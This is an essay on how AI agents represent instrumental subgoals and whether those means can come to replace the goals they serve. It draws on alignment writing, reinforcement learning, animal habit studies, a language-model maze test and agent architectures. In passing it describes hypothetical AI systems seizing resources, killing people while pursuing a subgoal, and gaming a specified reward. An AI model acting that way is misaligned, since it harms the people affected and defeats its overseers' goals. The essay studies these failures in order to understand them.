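# How AI agents represent instrumental subgoals, and whether those subgoals persist or replace the goals they serve

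## Means, ends and what it would be for one to replace the other

A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental subgoal is something it pursues only because it expects doing so to help it reach another goal. Philosophers have long called these ends and means. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems now often work as agents. They take many steps towards an outcome, and most of those steps are useful only for reaching it. An agent in this sense can be a person, a rat in a laboratory, a program that learns by trial and error, or a language model with access to tools. Some researchers worry that an artificial agent will come to pursue its means as ends. How likely that is depends partly on what form a subgoal takes inside the agent and on what makes it disappear.

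### The key, the door and the prize

An agent is in a room with a locked door. A prize is behind the door, and the key is somewhere on the floor. The agent wants only the prize for its own sake, but it needs the key to open the door and must open the door to reach the prize. Taking the prize is its terminal goal, while opening the door and fetching the key are instrumental subgoals. The goal that a subgoal serves is its parent goal, so opening the door is the parent of fetching the key, and taking the prize is the parent of opening the door.

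The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) set out this vocabulary of parent and child goals in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length essay on the goals of AI systems. In his account, if A is desirable and the agent predicts that B will lead to A, then B becomes desirable too, for as long as the agent wants A and believes the prediction. In one example, A has a desirability of 14.81 and an event has an 83% chance of bringing A about, so the event has a desirability of 12.29, the product of the two numbers. The event has no other source of desirability, and a child goal that loses its parent "dies" unless it has another.

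In a 2007 essay, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky describes a decision-maker with no subgoals. It needs a list of actions, a list of outcomes, a value for each outcome, and the probability of each outcome given each action. His example is a sister with pneumonia. Her survival has a value of 1 and her death 0, and her chance of surviving is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without. Giving the drug therefore has an expected value of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3, and the calculation assigns no value to penicillin itself. When the calculation is too long to do, the agent can save effort by adopting a subgoal. It first picks an intermediate state that usually leads to the outcome, then looks for a way to reach that state. Yudkowsky advises dropping the subgoal in cases where reaching that state would not lead to the outcome. For example, ripping the door off a car with a steam shovel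 would let someone get in, but it would not help them go and buy chocolate.

An agent can value something as an end without pursuing it in every circumstance. Yudkowsky would withhold the penicillin if saving his sister meant that a black hole swallowed the Earth, but that doesn't imply he valued her life only as a means. Similarly, an agent that leaves a prize alone because someone has wired it to a bomb may still want the prize for its own sake. Something valued only as a means loses its value when it stops helping to achieve the end.

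Three terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from scores, give another way to describe the distinction. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which sets how likely it is to take each available action in each situation. Reward scores what happens now, and value is the total reward the agent can expect from now on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses reward to express a person's terminal goals and models an instrumental goal as a state with high value but a slightly negative reward of its own. To simplify, suppose the prize brings a reward of 10 and everything else brings 0. An agent holding the key gets the prize nine times in ten, while an agent that has yet to find the key gets it half the time. Picking up the key then brings no reward, but it raises the value of the agent's situation from 5 to 9.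 If the door were removed, the key would add no value, because the agent would do equally well with or without it.

### What a subgoal is made of, and how long it lasts

An agent can encode the subgoal "get the key" in several ways. A program may store it as an entry in a list that it can look up and delete. A planner may pass the key's position as a target to a lower controller, which moves the legs and has no information about prizes. Another agent may only assign values to squares, with higher values nearer the key, and move to higher-valued squares without any separate representation of the key as a goal. In a neural network, the subgoal may be a pattern of activity, which a researcher might detect with a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from the network's internal activity. A language-model agent may write "first find the key" as a line of text and read it back at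 the next step.

A subgoal is explicitly represented if some identifiable item in the agent stands for it and guides what the agent does. It is implicit if it shows in the agent's values or behaviour without any such item. Yudkowsky warns beside his diagram of a choice that a box labelled "Goal B" need not be a data structure and may be a whole complex of memories and experiences. He also gives the example of people who always leave for the airport thirty minutes early, whether or not they expect delays. The rule serves the goal of catching the plane, but a person may follow it without representing it as a subgoal.

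A subgoal may guide behaviour for part of one task, carry over from task to task, or survive further training, which changes the network itself. How long it lasts doesn't depend simply on whether it is explicit or implicit. A subgoal written as text can disappear as soon as the agent moves on, or stay in a file for a year. A burst of network activity lasts only moments, but the trained connections that produce the same burst whenever a key comes into view can persist across many tasks. A subgoal can also last a long time and still be only a means, just as people keep a house key for decades and hand it over when they move.

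### Subgoal stomp

Yudkowsky uses the term "subgoal stomp" for cases where a means replaces its end. The AI Alignment Forum's *subgoal stomp* page, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for alignment researchers, describes two forms. In the first, the designer gives the agent the right goals, but they shift and a subgoal replaces the goal above it. The page compares this to a person who sets out to get rich in order to live better and, after years of hard work, becomes a workaholic who cares only about money. In the second, the designer specifies a means as the goal. For example, a designer who mistakes smiles for what matters tells a machine to maximise them, and it tiles the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Similarly, a manager pays a bonus for every bug her staff find and fix, so the engineers produce bugs that are easy to find and fix.

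In 2001, the stomp was a milder problem than a takeover inside the agent. Yudkowsky imagined an AI asked to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. It converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone, presumably including the person who wanted the answer. He thought this could happen if the AI pursued a subgoal without looking far enough ahead to see that it would defeat the parent goal, a larger version of putting your shoes on before your socks. The agent keeps its original goal but makes a mistake in pursuing it. Yudkowsky expected such mistakes to become rarer as AI systems grew more intelligent. But greater intelligence would not fix an agent whose ends have changed, which is the case the Forum's page describes.

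The designer's error also differs in that it replaces nothing inside the agent. The smile-maximiser never had a better goal to lose. If a designer wants prizes but rewards the agent for keys, then keys are an end for that agent from the start. Marklund and colleagues prove that in one small constructed environment, even a slight error of this kind leads to the worst possible result. The Forum's page gives "goal displacement" as the standard name for subgoal stomp in general, but the term is more useful if it refers only to the change within the agent. In that sense, goal displacement happens when an agent comes to pursue for its own sake something it earlier pursued only as a means, whether or not it still pursues the goal that the means served.

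The definition includes "alongside" because an agent may come to value keys for their own sake while still valuing prizes. That would count as displacement even though the agent would still collect every prize. Goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the objective it was given, is a broader notion because it doesn't have to involve a means.

### Breaking the link between means and end

Watching the agent in the ordinary room, where the door is locked, will not show whether displacement has happened, because an agent that wants the prize and an agent that wants the key both walk to the key. Marklund and colleagues give a similar example, in which Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike the taste and want to be healthy. An assistant trying to help her would cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second,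 but her choice is the same in both. Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, notes that people can mistake a means for an end when the two reliably go together in typical circumstances, as the key and the prize always do in the locked room.

The usefulness test separates a means from its end by making the means useless, or the end worthless, and checking whether the agent still pursues the means. One version removes the door but leaves the prize as attractive as before, so the agent no longer needs the key. The other keeps the door but spoils the prize, so the key still works but leads to nothing the agent wants. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay opens with an example like the first version. A man pockets his car keys to drive to the supermarket for chocolate, hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, and takes the keys out again. He still wants chocolate, and orders a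 chocolate pizza.

Psychologists have run both versions on animals for decades. *Hierarchical Action Control* counts an action as goal-directed only if it responds both to changes in what it causes and to changes in how much the result is worth. The removed door corresponds to "contingency degradation". In the procedure described in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, an animal learns to press a lever for food, then presses less when experimenters give it the same food whether it presses or not. The spoiled prize corresponds to "devaluation", in which experimenters let the animal eat its fill of one reward before testing it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed the lever less after 45 minutes of free access to the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on a different flavour. The lever delivered nothing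 during these tests. If it had delivered the reward, the mice could have learned during the test that pressing brought something they didn't want, and a drop in pressing would have shown only that they learned quickly.

Both versions are worth running because they break different links in the chain. Suppose an agent ignores the key when there is no door, but fetches it and opens the door when the prize is worthless. This agent still treats keys as a means to open doors, but its door-opening no longer depends on the value of the prize.

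### Four agents that fetch the key

At least four conditions make an agent pursue keys persistently. The usefulness test identifies only the one in the first row of the table below. To tell the others apart, we also need to remind the agent what the key was for, and to move the key in a room where everything else is normal.

| Why the agent fetches the key | Key useless or prize worthless | Agent reminded what the key was for | Key moved |
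|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but derived drive | Stops, if no other goal needs keys | Already takes this into account | Finds the key |
| Forgotten parent goal | Carries on | Stops | Finds the key |
| Habit | Carries on | May carry on | Tends to go to the old place |
| New end | Carries on | Carries on | Finds the key |

The instrumental convergence thesis concerns the derived drive. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, which uses decision theory to examine whether the thesis is true, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow summarizes it as the claim that "a wide range of ends have common means". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that many intelligent agents would therefore be likely to seek resources, whatever their final goals. He gives the example of an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to repeatedly check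 that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, as long as it had nothing better to do. To an observer, it would seem to want resources for their own sake, though it would be acquiring them only to serve its paperclip goal. Bostrom is wary of the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, and people reliably file their tax returns without having a drive to do so. He also expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it learns more.

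The strength and persistence of a subgoal are therefore no evidence that it has replaced the goal it serves, but they make replacement harder to test for. An agent that hoards keys because most rooms have locked doors will keep hoarding them after someone removes a single door, and a tester who stopped there would wrongly conclude that it values keys for their own sake. The tester has to remove every use for the keys. This is feasible in a laboratory, but it may be impossible in practice for money or computing power, which are useful for almost any goal and are the resources that the worry is mostly about.

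An agent that has forgotten its parent goal still has the subgoal "get the key" but not the reason for it. It keeps pursuing the key under both versions of the test, because nothing in it connects the key to the door or the prize any longer. Until someone restores that connection, it may look exactly like an agent that values keys for their own sake. Yudkowsky mentions a mild form of this forgetting, in which some subgoals are out of date because a change to the parent goal takes time to reach them. The Forum's workaholic is an ambiguous case, because he both forgets his original goal and values money as an end in itself. These conditions differ, since a man who has merely forgotten might book a holiday when a friend asks him what the money was for. If no reminder can ever reach the agent, the difference probably matters little to anyone dealing with it.

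*Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) reports that cognitive neuroscience commonly defines habits as behaviours that are triggered by a stimulus and not driven by a representation of a current goal. Repetition produces them. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who asks an AI for the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks. When the programmer asks one day at 7:13, the AI answers "Six-thirteen" because it has formed the habit of starting with "six". It would be odd to say that the AI had come to value the number six. A habit of fetching the key carries on after the key has lost its use, just as a new end would, which is one reason why insensitivity to consequences is poor proof of either. But a habit ties a particular movement to a particular situation, whereas Yudkowsky's glossary lists the use of different actions in different contexts to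 reach a single goal among the signs of goal-oriented behaviour. If the key is not in its usual corner, an agent that wants it will look for it, while an agent with a habit of fetching it will tend to walk to the corner anyway.

In the remaining case, the key has become an end for the agent. The agent keeps fetching the key when it is useless, even after a reminder, and finds new routes to it when the old one fails. This behavior does not quite establish displacement, because an agent whose designer rewarded it for getting keys from the start would behave the same way. Displacement is a change, so the evidence must include an earlier test in which the same agent did not fetch the key when it was useless.

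In the ordinary room, all four agents walk to the key and pick it up. An agent that had lost all interest in the prize might reveal this by stopping there, but one that wants both the key and the prize, or that opens the door out of habit, goes on through the door like the others. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* points out that even with rats, researchers can safely tell a goal-directed action from a habitual one only after they have changed the outcome and seen what the animal does.

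### Running the test

A bad test can find an attachment where none exists. The agent has to know about the change, and the change has to be real. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that experimenters who fail to make an outcome fully worthless will mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Fetching the key should also take the agent out of its way, since an agent with no interest in the key may still pick it up if it lies on its route. Some agents also follow a means as a standing rule. The traveller who leaves early even on a day when the roads are clear would fail a test conducted only on that day, but Yudkowsky explains her behaviour in entirely instrumental terms. She cannot foresee every cause of delay, and missing a flight is far worse than waiting half an hour.

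It is also possible to make the opposite error and conclude that an agent has formed no habit because it stops an action that has become useless. Stopping shows that the agent can respond to the change under those conditions, but it doesn't quite show that none of its behavior has become automatic. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three preregistered experiments in which people who had pressed a key for reward over three days of extended training cut back just as much as less-trained people when pressing began to work against them. Perhaps three days of practice formed no habit, or perhaps people had a habit and overrode it once the consequences changed.

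*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a language model in almost exactly this room. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, moved one square at a time through small mazes that it could see in full as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that were not on a best route to the goal went towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

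The fall from 100% to 17% mostly supports the view that the key was a means. Some of the 17% may be accidental, because the model picks up a key automatically when it steps on the key's square. The model's moves towards the key are harder to explain as accidents, but they do not show that the key had replaced the original goal. The model is unlikely to have forgotten what the key was for, since the instructions explained the purpose of keys and doors. Nobody trained the model between mazes either, so the means had no opportunity to become an end. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the attraction came from training text in which keys go with progress in games. That would make it more like a habit than a new goal. They also argue that behaviour alone cannot settle what an agent's goals are, so they probed the network's internal activity as well.

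## Subgoals that exist only as values

An agent can fetch a key without internally representing fetching it as a goal. In *Re: ethics is knowable* (2001), a message to an online discussion list, Yudkowsky wrote that one can always view an ideal goal system as having no subgoals, only individual decisions. He called subgoals "way stations" that save computing power and make the mind more complicated. He also distinguished a subgoal, which is "a category of cognitive object", from a child goal, which is a relation between two goals, such as fetching the key and opening the door. That relation can hold, and the agent can act on it, even if the agent contains no such object.

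Yudkowsky made this claim about an ideal system. Whether a limited agent can also do without subgoals depends on how it works out the key's value and how much computation that takes.

### How the key gets its value

Reinforcement learning usually defines value with the Bellman equation, which relates the value of each situation to the value of the situations that follow it. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* gives the general form, which averages over everything the agent might do and everything that might result. If the agent follows one route and each action has one certain result, the equation shrinks to:

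V(now) = reward + γ × V(next)

V is value, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose that the discount factor γ is 0.9, the prize gives a reward of 1 and nothing else gives any. The agent starts empty-handed, picks up the key, opens the door and takes the prize. At the open door, the prize is one move away, so the value there is 1. With the key in hand and the door still shut, the next move brings no reward and leads to a situation with a value of 1, so the value is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. At the start, it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that always moves to the most valuable situation within reach will fetch the key. The agent has no separate entry for the subgoal "get the key", only these three values, which rise towards the prize.

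If the prize becomes worthless, the agent's response depends on how it gets its values. A planner computes them when it has to choose, using a model of the world that records which action leads where. Once it learns that the prize is worth 0, it computes 0 for the door, the key and the start before taking a step. An agent with cached values stores these three numbers and corrects them only through experience. After each move, it adds the reward it received to the discounted stored value of its new situation, and compares the total with the stored value of the situation it left. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* gives the standard formula for this gap, the temporal-difference error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent closes a tenth of the gap with each update.

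Suppose this learner keeps walking the same route and updates the value of each situation as it moves to the next. The value of the open door falls by a tenth on every trial, so after n trials it is 0.9^n. The key's value falls more slowly, because the learner corrects it towards the door's stored value, which is also out of date. On each trial the key keeps nine tenths of its own value and gains 0.09 times the door's value, so after n trials its value is 0.9^n(0.9 + 0.1n).

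| Situation | Good prize | Planner, worthless prize | Cached values after 1 trial | After 2 | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Key in hand | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Door open | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

After ten trials, holding the key has almost twice the value of standing at the open door, which reverses the original order, where values rose towards the prize. The key also keeps its value longer, taking 37 trials to drop below 0.1, compared with 22 for the door. If the experimenter instead removes the door and leaves the prize, the key's value begins to fall on the first trial and reaches 0.31 after ten, because the agent now finds that nothing follows the key. A cached value therefore goes out of date in both versions of the usefulness test, but it lasts longer when the change happens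 further from the key.

### When the food goes bad

An agent with only cached values should fail the devaluation test. Experimenters make the food unappealing away from the lever, so the animal never experiences pressing the lever and getting food it dislikes, and the stored value of pressing does not change. The animal should press at its old rate when the test begins, and should slow down only as fast as an animal whose food is still good.

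Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of what they did. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had earned and the others an aversion to the free food. When the lever no longer delivered food, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. Further tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a stronger aversion in one group does not explain the difference. The rats must have connected pressing with a particular food, and that food with its current value, rather than storing only a value for pressing.

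After extensive training, rats can go on pressing a lever for food they no longer want. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) credit Dickinson and his colleagues with first demonstrating this. One common explanation is that animals have a goal-directed system and a habit system, and that repetition shifts control from the first to the second. Dickinson later attributed the effect to overtrained rats no longer experiencing how changes in their pressing change what they get, rather than to the amount of training itself. Rats also kept pressing for unwanted food after limited training if their rate of pressing had little effect on their rate of reward.

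Even rats do not always show the overtraining effect. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats given alcohol before the test pressed less on the lever that had earned them alcohol, both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. Some rats became less sensitive with time, while others became more so.

The effect is even harder to produce in people. Tricomi and colleagues found that people who had trained for three days kept responding for a snack after eating their fill of it, more than people who had trained for one day. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to get a similar result, twice with Tricomi's task, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had 6 practice trials and others 99, and then the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist.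 In another, people pressed keys to earn popcorn and M&Ms. The one-day group averaged 2,105 presses and the three-day group 11,407. After eating as much of one snack as they wanted, both groups pressed less for it, and they were equally sensitive to the change. The extra practice seemed to change how pressing felt, since the three-day group agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to".

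In De Wit and colleagues' experiments, people kept making some responses for outcomes they no longer wanted, as they would out of habit, but longer training did not increase those responses. The researchers caution that even longer training might have done so, and that the stress of lying in a noisy brain scanner may have strengthened habits in Tricomi's participants. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and again found no effect of training. They suspect that people kept responding because the devaluation was incomplete.

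Two newer methods have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a mobile phone game in which longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who had the most training and the most rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding within one session of about an hour, although the researchers had to exclude about half the participants from one version of the experiment and 30% from the next. People probably can form habits in a laboratory, but repetition alone doesn't reliably produce them.

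The human evidence that habits are cached values is poor. De Wit and colleagues cite studies that used a separate task to estimate how much each person relied on a model of the world and how much on cached values. Only reliance on a model predicted who would respond to devaluation. In the mobile phone game, reliance on cached values was even associated with goal-directed behaviour. A habit may have no value attached, in which case an agent could not weigh it against alternatives as it can an action with a cached value.

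The devaluation experiments therefore count against the simplest version of an agent without subgoals, one that has only a table of cached values, but not against a planner without subgoals. A rat that stops pressing the lever may have dropped a subgoal of pressing it, or may have worked out afresh what pressing would bring, and its behaviour would be the same in both cases.

### Storing where each step leads

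The successor representation falls between the planner and the cache. For each situation, it stores how often the agent can expect to visit every other situation, with later visits counting for less. To get a value, the agent multiplies these forecasts by the current rewards and adds up the results. In the room, its forecast of getting the prize is 1 at the open door, 0.9 with the key in hand and 0.81 at the start. If the prize is worth 1, these forecasts equal the values given earlier. If the prize becomes worthless, the agent multiplies all three forecasts by 0 and stops valuing the key at once, without searching through possible routes.

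A blocked route causes the agent more trouble than a spoiled prize. Suppose the prize is still good, but a tester carries the agent to the door and lets it discover that the doorway is bricked up. The agent learns that the door no longer leads to the prize, but its forecasts for the key and the start remain 0.9 and 0.81 until it has walked the route again. The next time it begins at the start, it will therefore go for the key. The agent fails this version of the usefulness test even though it passes when the prize is spoiled, so a tester who ran only the devaluation version would mistake it for a planner.

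People partly show this pattern. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) had 58 people play short games in which sequences of three pictures ended in rewards. Once people had learned the sequences, the researchers swapped either the rewards at the ends or the links between the middle pictures and the ends. They showed people only the middle and end of each altered sequence, then asked which opening picture they now preferred. People adjusted to both changes, but more fully to the changed rewards. A planner would have adjusted equally well to both, and a learner with cached values would have adjusted to neither.

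A second experiment added a condition to test whether people simply find rewards easier to learn than routes. Players moved through the rooms of a castle, and then a large new reward made it worth taking a different exit from one of the middle rooms. Only a reward had changed, but the forecasts stored for the first room were now wrong because they were based on the old exit. People did about as badly as they did with changed routes, and worse than they did with an ordinary change of reward. A successor representation alone doesn't fit the results either, because it would have left people completely unable to adjust to changed routes. Momennejad and colleagues got the best fit from a model that combined stored forecasts with fresh planning.

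At the start, a successor representation does include a forecast, with a weight of 0.9, that the agent will soon hold the key. But the agent doesn't aim for the situations it forecasts. When the prize becomes worthless, the forecast about the key doesn't change, but it no longer influences what the agent does.

### What a midpoint saves

Even if planning handles every change correctly, it can require too much computation for an agent to rely on it alone. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4^12, or about 16.8 million, possible 12-step routes. If the agent already knows the route's halfway point, it can search for two six-step routes instead. Each search covers 4^6 = 4,096 possibilities, so the total is 8,192, about two thousand times fewer. Even trying a hundred different midpoints would take only about a twentieth of the original work. Yudkowsky had this saving in mind when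 he called subgoals way stations.

How much search a midpoint saves depends on the problem. On a board of 100 squares, all 16.8 million routes use the same squares, so a planner can compute one value per square without listing the routes. An agent that can reason backwards from the prize can instead search from both ends until the two searches meet, which saves about as much without choosing a midpoint in advance. Midpoints help most when there are too many situations to value one by one and reasoning backwards is hard.

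A badly chosen subgoal can slow an agent's learning more than having no subgoal at all. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) simulated agents that learned by trial and error to cross a set of rooms joined by doorways. An agent with routines for reaching the doorways found the shortest path much sooner than one with no routines. An agent whose routines led into the corners of the rooms learned much more slowly than either. They define the best set of subgoals as the one that minimises the average number of attempts an agent needs to solve the tasks it may face. In the rooms, the best subgoals were the doorways. The other environments they analysed had similar bottlenecks, which are narrow links between regions that are otherwise well connected.

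People seem to find these bottlenecks without instruction. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* describes an experiment in which Solway and colleagues taught ten people to travel around a small network, then asked them to name one point on the shortest route between its two halves. They overwhelmingly named the point that joined the halves. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) ran a much harder test, with 806 people and 30 randomly chosen networks. They propose that people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning without making the route much worse. This theory fitted people's choices better than Solway and colleagues' theory did.

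The experiments with networks and the arithmetic of search explain why a limited agent would form subgoals while planning, but not why it would keep them afterwards. An agent can discard a midpoint as soon as it has a route. It needs a further reason to keep one, such as the reason philosophers give for having intentions, which is that they spare a person with limited time from deliberating again at every step. *Learning to Decompose* reports that human-like preferences for subgoals emerge in neural networks that learn to travel through graphs, but a preference for good midpoints doesn't prove that an agent keeps a list of them.

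### What a capable agent has to know

A planner needs a model of the world, and sufficiently capable agents may be unable to do without one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its design or training. Their agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence such as "first this, then that", and chooses actions based on the goal and everything that has happened so far. Two numbers describe its ability. The first, n, is the length of the longest sequences it can handle. The second, δ (delta), is the largest proportion by which its chance of success may fall below that of the best possible agent.

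The proof works by putting choices to the agent. Someone gives it a goal that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways, and its action reveals which way is more likely to succeed. Enough of these choices pin down the probability P that a given action in a given situation has a given result. The remaining error is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose an agent handles sequences of up to 51 subgoals and falls at most 10% short of the best possible performance. If an outcome happens half the time, the agent's choices reveal that probability to within about 0.11. The error is smaller for agents that handle longer sequences. But an agent whose goals all concern the result of its next action can perform perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

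Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees everything, that the number of situations is finite and that the rules of the environment never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. Richens and colleagues also tested their original method in a simulated random world of 20 situations and five actions, with agents that broke one of the method's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The method still recovered an accurate model as long as the agents did well on average.

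The theorem's subgoals are part of the goal that someone gives the agent. The theorem doesn't show that the agent stores these subgoals or creates others. The agent doesn't need a record of which ones it has completed, because it can work this out from the history each time it acts. The theorem shows only that someone who knew how the agent would act on every goal could reconstruct the agent's model. As Richens and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the agent uses that model to plan.

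The cached-value learner in the room is not a counterexample, because it can pursue only one prize and would have to relearn its values for a different one. A general agent could still use only cached values if it had them for every goal it might receive, but together those values would contain a model of its environment. In principle, such an agent has enough information to work out that a key has become useless, but it may still act on an outdated value.

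### Old values that look like ends

If an agent keeps its subgoals in a list, a means could become an end when its entry loses its link to the parent goal but stays in the list. An agent that has only values has no such entry, and the key would become an end for it only if the key itself were rewarded. A planner recalculates the key's value from its goals each time, so the key loses its value once it no longer serves them. A cached value can persist for a while after that, but it is still an estimate of future reward, and an error in that estimate doesn't make the key an end.

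An outdated estimate can be very hard to tell from an end by watching an agent's behavior. Suppose that the learner with the worthless prize can also walk to another corner for a small treat with a steady value of 0.5. It prefers the key for 15 trials, until the key's estimated value drops to 0.49, and then switches to the treat. It no longer visits the key, so it never corrects the estimate. If the treat runs out months later, the agent goes back to fetching the key, even though the key has been useless all along. An observer who infers the agent's goals from this behavior could easily conclude that the key itself is rewarding.

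A reminder that the prize is worthless would not help, because this learner can use that information only by experiencing it. Moving the key may help. If the learner attached its values to places, it will walk to the empty corner where the key used to be. If it attached them to the sight of a key, it will go wherever the key is moved, and it will then have behaved like an agent with a new end in every test so far.

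Repeating the test distinguishes an agent that has only learned to value the key from one that gets a reward from the key itself. If the first agent is still learning, it will lose interest after fetching enough useless keys, whereas the second will not. The key's learned value takes another 22 trips to fall from 0.49 to below 0.1. If someone switches learning off after the fifteenth trial, the value stays at 0.49 however many useless keys the agent collects, so the test no longer works.

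## Subgoals stored as records, with rules for dropping them

A program can also store "get the key" as a record. Deleting the record ends the subgoal at once, whereas the learner with cached values fetched dozens of useless keys before it stopped. But a record stays until something deletes it, and designers have proposed several rules for when that should happen.

### A stack of subgoals

Soar, a general problem-solving system that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s, creates a subgoal whenever it gets stuck, which its designers call an impasse. For example, it may have selected opening a door as its next action but have no rule for opening a locked one. Soar then adds the subgoal of resolving the impasse to a stack, where each item depends on the one beneath it. Work on this subgoal may lead to another impasse, such as not having the key, which adds another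 subgoal on top.

Soar deletes a subgoal, along with everything stacked on it, when it resolves the impasse that created the subgoal or when the impasse disappears for some other reason. For example, if someone else opens a door, Soar deletes the subgoals of unlocking it and finding the key. A subgoal can't outlast its parent because its place in the stack links the two.

Soar may keep what it learned from the subgoal, however. Its learning mechanism, chunking, turns the solution into a new rule, such as "if the door is locked and a key is in view, pick up the key". The next time Soar encounters a locked door, it can apply this rule without creating a subgoal. The rule's conditions include only the facts Soar used to solve the original problem. If Soar solved it without checking the prize's value, the rule will apply even when the prize is worthless. The rule is more like a habit than a new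 end, because it only links a situation to an action, and other rules can override it.

### Why a limited agent keeps its intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that because people have limited time to think, they need intentions that resist reconsideration. Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned this argument into a design for artificial agents in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. The longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions. An agent that reconsidered its best action at every moment might spend all its time on answers that were already out of date.

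In their design, plans reduce how much the agent has to think in two ways. First, a plan gives the agent a specific problem to solve. For example, someone who has decided to read a certain book today has to work out whether to borrow it from the library or buy it, and can ignore most of the other things they might do. Second, the agent can rule out options that are incompatible with its existing plans before weighing them. Both depend on plans being fairly stable, since an agent that constantly reconsiders its plans saves no effort.

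An agent with incomplete knowledge must sometimes change its plans, so Bratman and colleagues add a "filter override", a set of conditions under which the agent reconsiders its plan despite the filter. Suppose the agent is on its way to the key when it sees that the door is already open. Walking straight through is incompatible with its plan to collect the key first, so the filter discards that option unless an open door is one of the override conditions. If the override is too sensitive, the agent keeps stopping to reconsider plans that it often decides to keep. If it isn't sensitive enough, the agent sticks to plans that it would have changed after a moment's thought. In this example, it would fetch a key it no longer needs, even though it doesn't value the key for its own sake.

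### Three ways to be committed

Cohen and Levesque's *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990) specifies when an agent can drop a goal. In their theory, an agent with a persistent goal wants something that it believes is not yet true, and it keeps the goal until it believes that it has achieved it or never will. They also describe a weaker commitment that lets the agent drop the goal if it stops believing a stated reason for it.

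The agent drops a subgoal under the escape clause only when the reason the designer wrote down no longer holds. If the reason for getting the key is "the door is locked", the agent drops the subgoal when it finds the door open, but still fetches the key if the prize has spoiled and the door is locked. If the reason is "I want the prize", the agent drops the subgoal when the prize spoils but keeps it when the door is open. Each clause passes one version of the usefulness test and fails the other, because it covers only one link between the key and the prize.

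Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intentions as separate from beliefs and goals. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, and in this design an agent's intentions are the courses of action it has committed itself to. They define three strategies for keeping an intention, which look like this for the key, in simplified notation:

- Blind: INTEND(get key) until BELIEVE(have key)
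- Single-minded: INTEND(get key) until BELIEVE(have key) or not BELIEVE(can get key)
- Open-minded: INTEND(get key) until BELIEVE(have key) or not GOAL(get key)

The table shows what happens to the intention under each strategy, and under the two escape clauses, when the agent learns of a change.

| Rule for keeping the intention | Key becomes unobtainable | Door found open | Prize spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
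| Blind | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Single-minded | Drops it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Open-minded | Drops it | Drops it only if the key is no longer a goal | Drops it only if the key is no longer a goal |
| Escape clause: "the door is locked" | Drops it | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Escape clause: "I want the prize" | Drops it | Keeps it | Drops it |

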